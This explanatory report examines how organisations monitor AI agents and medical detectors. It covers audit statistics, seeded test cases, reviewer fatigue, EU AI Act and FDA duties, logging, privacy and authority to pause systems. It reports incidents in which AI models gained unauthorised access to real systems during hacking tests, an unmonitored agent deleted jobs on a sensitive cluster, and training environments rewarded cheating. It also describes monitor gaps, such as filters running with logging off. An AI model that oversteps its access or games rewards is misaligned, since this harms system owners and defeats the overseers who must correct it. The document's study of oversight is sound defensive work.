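If reviewers read 500 unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, up to 0.6% of the rest, or 6,000 in a million, may still be bad. The true number could be zero or the 20 in the example, and the audit is too small to distinguish them. To show that no more than 20 in a million are bad, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 transcripts without finding a bad one. At half an hour each, this would take one person 75,000 hours, or about 40 years of work.

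The limit is higher still if the readers miss some bad transcripts. If they recognise only 75% of them and find none in a sample of 500, the limit is 0.8%, or 8,000 in a million.

An audit report needs to include the number of cases read. Anthropic gave the hours its researchers spent manually reading transcripts but not the number of transcripts they chose at random, so nobody can use that reading to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Even 100 randomly chosen transcripts with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

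Random audits are much more informative when failures are common. In the earlier hospital example, radiologists who read 500 unflagged scans would expect to find four or five missed bleeds. For coding agents, random audits are still worth some time because they can reveal kinds of problems that nobody thought to plant, but they can't replace seeded cases for measuring how well the chain catches rare sabotage.

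### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

Rare failures are also harder for reviewers to catch because people tend to miss targets that seldom appear, which psychologists call the "low-prevalence effect." A reviewer who has closed hundreds of false alarms in a row may expect the next case to be false too and stop reading before reaching the evidence.

How much this affects reviewers of agent transcripts is unknown. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people behind the monitors. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The automated stages have received more attention. For example, Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to test automated reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

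A disclosure from Anthropic shows that human review can fail. The company monitors its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, for faults such as loopholes that reward cheating. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Rarity probably doesn't explain these mistakes, since Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments during a month-long freeze in April. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. A second person could also re-examine a random sample of dismissed flags, because wrongly dismissed ones are otherwise counted as false alarms.

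The US Transportation Security Administration tests this stage by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measuring how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients or face sanctions. The tester knows the test samples' results, but the laboratory does not.

A team that reviews agent transcripts could do the same with little extra work. Suppose it reads 50 cases a week and a serious one turns up only every ten weeks. Adding three test cases a week would raise the share of serious cases from 0.2% to about 6%, so reviewers would have more reason to expect one. At half an hour each, the test cases would take 1.5 hours a week. After a year, the team would have 156 results, enough to estimate a 75% escalation rate to within about 7 points.

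The same method works for approvals, where Pistillo and colleagues also recommend planting flawed proposals. They cite a trial in which 86% of the time people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour, so automation bias may be as strong for approvals as it is for alerts.

Test results probably overstate how well reviewers do in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. If most alarming transcripts turn out to be planted, a reviewer may also mistake a real attack for a test and respond slowly. To prevent this, reviewers should have to take the same first steps in every case, such as pausing the agent, and learn only afterwards whether the case was planted. Test cases should also vary enough that nobody can recognise them by their style.

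### A setting that turned off the log

Seeded cases can also reveal that a monitor isn't running at all. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

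The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing recorded the exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged, and none went to review. Anyone who checked the list of flags would have found it empty and could have taken this as good news.

Turning off a monitor's logging should require a separate decision from turning off its blocking. There can be good reasons to turn off blocking, for instance so that testers can study a model's answers, but conversations without blocking are the ones that most need a record.

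The second lesson is to treat an absence of flags as a possible fault. The Next Web reports that, in a later review, Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. That is about 25 a week, so a week with no flags should have prompted an investigation. An alarm for a sudden drop would not have helped, because the classifiers had never run on these platforms and there was no earlier count for comparison. A harmless daily test message on every platform, designed to always trigger a flag, would have exposed the problem on the first day.

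The company also needs a complete list of platforms to test. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a test limited to the platforms in that report would have missed them.

Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. Of the 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safeguard tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

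This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show how many harmful exchanges Sonnet 5 missed. A random audit couldn't measure that well either. If staff read 500 unflagged exchanges and found no harmful ones, the harmful rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 800,000 exchanges among 133 million. Planting known harmful exchanges in the data before the search would have given a direct estimate of Sonnet 5's recall.

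Even this limited checking requires raw records. An unmonitored agent once deleted jobs on one of Anthropic's sensitive clusters. The company concluded that the agent had probably made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

### A search that had to be repeated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It found them by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Mowshowitz points out that the company had not noticed the incidents at the time and looked for them only after similar events at OpenAI.

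Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

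The first search missed an incident because it was in transcripts that nobody had reviewed, so a more accurate reviewer would not have helped. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked the right questions about such a search: which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. A company can answer these more reliably if it builds the list of transcripts from records of every test run and its network settings, and accounts for each run it leaves out.

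The wider search gives much better evidence, but finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of its accuracy. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and more often if engineers had designed it with those incidents in mind. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that few other developers could search on this scale, and that duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it.

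## Legal duties and responsibility under each design

If a monitor flags a problem and harm follows anyway, regulators, courts and the people affected will ask who should have acted. The answer depends partly on whether the monitor blocks actions automatically, alerts a person or saves cases for retraining.

The European Union's AI Act, which has some of the most detailed rules on these duties, divides most of them between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The vendor of a brain-bleed detector is a provider, and the hospital that uses the detector is a deployer. A company that builds coding agents for its own staff is both a provider and a deployer.

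| | Automatic mitigation | Human review | Periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Whoever set the rule and threshold in advance | The reviewer, case by case | Whoever approves the new version |
| What to record | The rule and version in force, and every action taken | What the reviewer saw and decided, and which alerts nobody opened | The training data, the test results, the reasons for release and a copy of the old version |
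| Who must be competent | The engineers who test the rule, and staff who can override it | Reviewers, who also need time and authority | The people who label cases and test the new version |
| What may count as a change to the product | A new rule or threshold | New instructions or a new display, but rarely new staff | The new version, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Who answers for harm | The organisations that built the rule and relied on it | The same organisations, though blame often falls on the reviewer | The provider, which can be a deployer that retrained the model |

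### Which EU rules apply, and from when

The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A brain-bleed detector falls under Annex I. Its duties could also become lighter, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

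The new dates cover the articles on logging (Article 12), human oversight (14), feedback loops (15) and deployers' duties (26). They don't cover those on reassessment after changes (43), monitoring after sale (72), incident reports (73) or explanations (86), which had the general start date of 2 August 2026. But these four articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining such systems are also postponed. The four articles will therefore probably have little effect before the later dates, although the amendment doesn't state this outright.

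Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives vendors a reason to delay useful updates. The amendment doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

A company's internal coding agents usually fall outside both annexes. However, a monitor that reads their transcripts also reads what employees asked them to do. Annex III includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers, so using the monitor to judge staff could make it a high-risk system. This is a good reason to keep agent monitoring separate from staff appraisals.

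### Who decides

With automatic mitigation, a person decides what the system will block when they set the threshold, perhaps months before it blocks anything. An organisation should therefore review a threshold change as carefully as it would a batch of individual decisions.

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't rule out automatic blocks, and a circuit breaker that switches off a faulty detector at night could help a provider comply. The Act requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

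Offline monitoring fits Article 14 less well. Someone who reads 50 transcripts a week can find a pattern of faults but can't reverse an output that has already taken effect. A high-risk system would probably need some form of oversight during use, with weekly review as a supplement. The same is true of retraining, which changes only later outputs.

### What to record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

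For most systems, the article doesn't list what each log entry must contain. It requires the names of the people who checked the result only for remote biometric identification. A hospital could therefore comply without recording why a radiologist dismissed an alert, which an investigator would need to know.

People affected by a decision may also need the record. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation if a deployer's decision relied on an Annex III system, had legal or similarly significant effects, and in their view harmed their health, safety or rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a person made the final choice, so a rejected job applicant could use it when a recruiter had reviewed the system's ranking.

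A patient whose bleed the detector missed usually couldn't use it, because medical devices fall under Annex I. The patient could use it if the detector also counted as an emergency triage system, which Annex III lists.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that an explanation of a decision must enable people to challenge it. In hiring, if the log holds only a score and a threshold, the deployer can explain that software flagged an applicant but not why a recruiter agreed. Human review therefore needs a fuller record than an automatic block does, because the reviewer's reasons are part of the decision.

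IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to deployers, calls it a common mistake for smaller organisations to assume that all this is the vendor's job. The adviser expects organisations to be judged on whether they can produce evidence of how they used, monitored and logged each system and escalated problems.

### Who must be competent

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-trained reviewer lacks the necessary authority if they can't pause an agent, and lacks the necessary support if they have only two minutes to review a transcript that takes half an hour.

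The July 2026 amendment weakened a different duty, in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that all staff who work with AI systems understand them well enough. They now have to help staff develop that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question placing the duty to address over-reliance mainly on the provider. Over-reliance depends on both the system's design and conditions of use such as time pressure, and the provider doesn't control a hospital's staffing. They also doubt that awareness is enough. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues supports that doubt, since people still relied on a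 rating after being warned that it could be wrong.

Regulators may also find the duty hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. Until one exists, results from seeded test cases are probably the best evidence an organisation can offer. For example, a 75% escalation rate on these cases shows how often a reviewer recognises a problem, which a certificate of course attendance does not.

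Qualified people are also scarce. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that experts are hard to hire and existing staff are hard to train. One warned that a shortage leads to "blind spots and overconfidence". With automatic mitigation and retraining, an organisation needs fewer reviewers, but it also needs engineers who can test a threshold or a new model, and they may be just as hard to find.

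### What counts as a change to the product

A provider must have a high-risk system assessed before selling it and again after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining that fits this definition legally makes the system a new one.

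Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so a model that engineers retrain by hand twice a year might not qualify. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so a provider that plans its retraining is likely to avoid a new assessment under either rule.

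A provider could describe in advance a procedure like the one Sadeghian and colleagues tested, including what triggers retraining, what data it uses, which tests the new version must pass and when to roll back. The vaguer the description, the harder it will be to show that it covered a particular update.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, works through harder cases using a tool that ranks job applicants:

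- The employer retrains it on the latest year of applications, and its accuracy shifts between demographic groups.
- The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate.

CERRE doesn't settle these cases, because much depends on what the first assessment covered. The second case matters for monitors too, because a threshold that triggers an automatic block is part of the system's behavior, and moving it can change the level of risk without new code or training data. Moving a threshold that only sends alerts to people leaves the system's outputs unchanged, but it can still weaken the oversight that the assessment relied on.

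An update can also cause harm through a system that nobody changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's model to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Another vendor's system monitors patients afterwards, with looser alarm limits for those whose estimated risk was low. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose a patient who would have scored 6% now scores 4% and falls into the low-risk class. The second system will then raise an alarm only after a larger deterioration, although nobody has tested it with the new scores.

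Judged separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The hospital may be the only organisation that can see both, so it needs to list which systems feed into others and retest any system that receives output from one that has changed.

A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained a purchased detector on its own reviewed alerts could become its provider this way. The original vendor would generally have to supply documentation, information about known limitations and technical access for testing. The monitor Fang and colleagues built avoids this shift in responsibility because it leaves the detector unchanged. However, software that analyses medical images can itself count as a medical device, so a hospital should check the monitor's legal status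 before using it.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. Retraining only on alerts that people have reviewed would create such a loop, as would training on reports by radiologists who had already seen the model's answer. Having people label a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output addresses both problems and gives the provider evidence to show an assessor.

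### Planned changes to medical models in the United States

Manufacturers in the United States normally need the FDA's permission again when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The agency's guidance on plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts. For a brain-bleed detector, they might contain the following:

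1. Description of modifications: the manufacturer will retrain the detector each year to find more faint bleeds and to work with two new types of scanner.
2. Modification protocol: the manufacturer specifies how it will collect scans, retrain the model, test it and release it. For example, the new version must find at least as many bleeds as the old one in every age group, with a false positive rate no more than one percentage point higher.
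3. Impact assessment: the manufacturer sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests control the risks.

Under the plan, the manufacturer can release the retrained version without a new application only if it passes these tests. The plan can cover automatic updates and versions adapted to individual hospitals, but the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The detector must also keep its intended use, so a plan for improving bleed detection couldn't authorise detecting skull fractures.

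These plans suit foreseeable drift, such as drift caused by new scanners. They are less useful when a monitor finds an unexpected fault, because the remedy may fall outside the plan and need a new application. A hospital also can't use the manufacturer's plan to authorise its own retraining.

A plan also doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when a model gets worse, so Fang and colleagues suggest in their policy brief that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after deployment. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, so such a requirement would affect a large share of the market.

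Two developments in 2026 affect this area but do not replace the plans. New FDA quality rules, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February and govern how manufacturers document design changes. The FDA has also asked for views on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, whose open-ended answers are harder to test against fixed limits than a detector's yes or no.

### Reporting harm and paying for it

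Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime and, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Much of that data has to come from deployers. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Providers may submit an incomplete first report.

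Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily remove the provider's duty to report serious incidents. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission considers an indirect causal link sufficient, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the draft has a deployer take over the provider's reporting duties if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights law, because device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

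Article 73 also affects retraining, because a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. An engineer who overwrites a faulty model with a corrected one could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The safer order is to take the model out of use, save a copy with its logs, inform the authorities and only then retrain.

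These rules don't determine who pays for the harm. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by continued learning under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Repeated monitor reports of declining performance could therefore strengthen a claim against a manufacturer that never retrained its model. Negligence claims against a hospital or its staff still depend mostly on national law.

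Agents make responsibility harder to assign. CERRE describes a general-purpose agent that is connected to a company's systems and starts doing work in a high-risk area that nobody deployed it to do. For example, a manager might ask an agent to "help fill this vacancy", and the agent might rank the applicants. Article 25 makes a company the provider when it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but here nobody clearly made that choice. CERRE asks for guidance on such cases. In the meantime, a company could add Annex III tasks to its monitor's list of concerns, so that the monitor alerts a person when an agent starts one.

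### Alerts that nobody answers

A recorded alert is evidence of what an organisation could have known, even if nobody opened it. The EU AI Act uses two standards of knowledge. The deadlines for incident reports start when an organisation "becomes aware" of a serious incident. A deployer must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend the system, as soon as it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk.

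A reviewer who reads an alert and confirms the harm has probably made the organisation aware of it. It is less clear whether an unopened alert does the same, and the Act doesn't address this. But many unopened alerts about the same fault could easily give a deployer reason to consider that there is a risk. If 42% of past alerts of that kind were real, about four of every ten unopened ones would be real on average.

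In a negligence claim, a court would also typically ask what a reasonable organisation should have known. If a log showed that the monitor had flagged an agent three weeks before the agent destroyed a customer's data, it would be hard for the organisation to argue that it had no reason to know of the risk.

However, no organisation can read everything. In the earlier example of a harmless new tool that set off many false alerts, the team left 164 alerts unread, about 11 of which were real. The company's legal position would be much stronger if it could show that it ranked the alerts by risk, counted the unread ones and told a manager who could add staff or pause agents. Raising the alert threshold without recording why would weaken its position.

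This exposure could tempt organisations to monitor less. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as one reason companies withhold information, and workshop participants pointed to a lack of incentives to report incidents. For high-risk systems, avoiding alerts by not monitoring would itself breach Articles 26 and 72. The temptation is stronger for internal coding agents, because those duties usually don't apply to them. One remedy comes from aviation, where the US regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential scheme. A similar scheme for AI incidents could make it less risky for organisations to look for problems than to ignore them.

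Within an organisation, every alert should end with a recorded outcome, such as confirmed, dismissed with a reason, merged with another case or expired unread. The most serious alerts also need a default action, so that a lack of response is not treated as approval. For example, the software could pause the agent if nobody opens an alert about possible sabotage within 30 minutes, which would combine human review with automatic mitigation.

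### Whether human review shifts the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

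One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which the operators received much of the blame. A control-room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. A reviewer who sees "no conflict found" on a transcript can be misled in the same way if the monitor never received the relevant log.

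Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Because the policies assume otherwise, he argues, they give false reassurance, make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility.

Findings from monitoring support the first objection. When the AI fact-checker was wrong, its reasoning and verdicts misled people. In the AISI incident, the alert came too late for anyone to prevent the first unsanctioned actions, so it makes no sense to blame a reviewer in a case like that.

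The law addresses some of this. Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for giving overseers authority and support, and Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee. If a reviewer had 200 alerts to read in a day, these rules suggest that the employer failed. But this protection depends on enforcement, which will be difficult without a standard for effective oversight. It also doesn't prevent an employer from dismissing the reviewer.

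Another reply is that removing the reviewer can leave nobody with the power to correct a mistake. A customer whose account is blocked automatically by software may face this problem. Human review can also work under the right conditions. People in the fact-checking experiment did better when they saw only the evidence, at least at first. These results are stronger evidence against badly designed review than against human review in general.

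Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, because it controls staffing, tools and deadlines. Approval before deployment can't catch individual errors that happen after that, so institutional oversight complements case-by-case review rather than replacing it.

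A company can apply the same principle without waiting for legislation. Before it holds a reviewer responsible for a missed case, it should be able to show that:

- the alert arrived while the reviewer could still prevent harm
- the alert contained the evidence needed to recognise the problem
- the reviewer had enough time to read it
- the reviewer could stop the system without asking permission
- reviewers in the same conditions usually catch similar planted cases

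If any of these is missing, the fault lies mainly with the design, and the company should correct it rather than just retrain the reviewer. A reviewer still bears some responsibility for individual misconduct, such as closing alerts without opening them.

### The privacy cost of reading and keeping transcripts

The records that make people accountable can also expose other people's private information. A transcript may contain a password, a customer's medical question or an employee's complaint about a manager. Automatic mitigation can often work without anyone reading the transcript or storing it for long. For human review, someone has to read it, and for retraining, the organisation has to keep it, sometimes for months.

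Rao and colleagues cite research showing that, even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify its user. They add that a company may be legally unable to share logs with outsiders, because the logs may contain personal data that can't be shared without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. A hospital and its vendor could therefore each hold part of the evidence about a fault and be unable to combine it.

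Longer retention has a safety benefit. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including for customers whose contracts had specified no retention. A hacking campaign can consist of requests that each look harmless, so the company can recognise it only by comparing requests over time. Anthropic also reports attacks in which someone used a stolen account or key against the customer that owned it, several of which it caught only by looking across many requests. Retention therefore protects those customers even though it reduces their privacy. A hospital or law firm may still reasonably object, because stored data can leak and a court can order a company to hand it over.

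Thirty days is also short for investigations. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins by its models, so even a company that met the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted the relevant logs before anyone looked for them. That case involved the company's own tests, where keeping logs for a long time does little harm to privacy. Records of customers' conversations should have a shorter limit.

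An organisation can reduce the cost by treating different records differently:

| Record | Who can read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcripts with personal data | Software only, unless the monitor or a random sample selects one | Weeks |
| Flagged transcripts | Assigned reviewers, with names and passwords hidden at first | Until the case and any appeal end |
| Records of decisions, versions and thresholds | Reviewers, engineers and auditors | Years |
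| Internal tests without personal data | Engineers and outside evaluators | Years |

These periods are a starting point, and the law may require longer ones for high-risk systems. The software should also log who opened each transcript, because otherwise reviewers could browse customers' conversations out of curiosity without anyone knowing.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A company should do the same for a transcript monitor that isn't classed as high-risk. Employees who know that colleagues may read their sessions can keep private matters out of them, and are less likely to move their work to unmonitored personal accounts.

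The brain-bleed monitor's performance differed by race, but a hospital might be unable to check for such differences because EU law restricts the use of data about ethnic origin. The July 2026 amendment extends to deployers a limited permission to use such data to detect and correct bias, but doesn't require them to check for it. They may use the data only if no other data would be enough, and they must protect it, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

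### Who should be able to pause a system

Each kind of alert needs a named person who is responsible for answering it, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Assigning responsibility achieves little unless that person also has the power to act. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the run continued for hours after a person had opened the case.

The power to pause a system could reasonably go to the product team, a separate safety or security team, or senior managers. The product team understands the system best but loses most from an interruption. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring, and one workshop participant asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" A separate safety or security team has less reason to keep a faulty system running, but it may pause too readily because it doesn't bear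 the losses. Senior managers can weigh both sides but are hard to reach at night.

The best arrangement is to make pausing easy and restarting hard. A needless pause usually costs hours of work, while a needless delay can cost something nobody can restore. The person who paused a system may also lack the information to judge whether it is safe again. The scope of the power should grow with seniority:

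| Action | Who can take it alone | Who approves the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside one output or pause one agent | Any reviewer or user | The reviewer |
| Pause all agents of one kind, or stop using a detector on one scanner | The reviewer on duty | The owner of that alert and the product team |
| Stop the whole service | The head of safety or the most senior person on duty | Senior management, with the safety team's agreement |

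Stopping a whole service can do harm too, so this arrangement needs a fallback. A hospital that switches off its detector has to tell radiologists that nothing is prioritising urgent scans any more. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. Article 14 reflects this by requiring that a stop halt the system "in a safe state". Teams should rehearse the procedure, because an untested stop button may not work.

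Vendors and deployers need to agree in advance on how to respond to a faulty detector. A hospital can stop using the detector, but only the vendor can withdraw it from every hospital where it has the same fault. The contract should specify whom the hospital calls, how quickly the vendor must answer and what happens if it doesn't. It should also forbid the vendor from changing the model remotely without notice, since the hospital's past error rates might not apply to the updated model.

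Reviewers also need to know that a reasonable pause won't harm their careers. An organisation can review needless pauses to improve the monitor, without counting them against the person who ordered them. If a company has had hundreds of serious alerts and nobody has ever paused a system, its reviewers may not be free to do so in practice.
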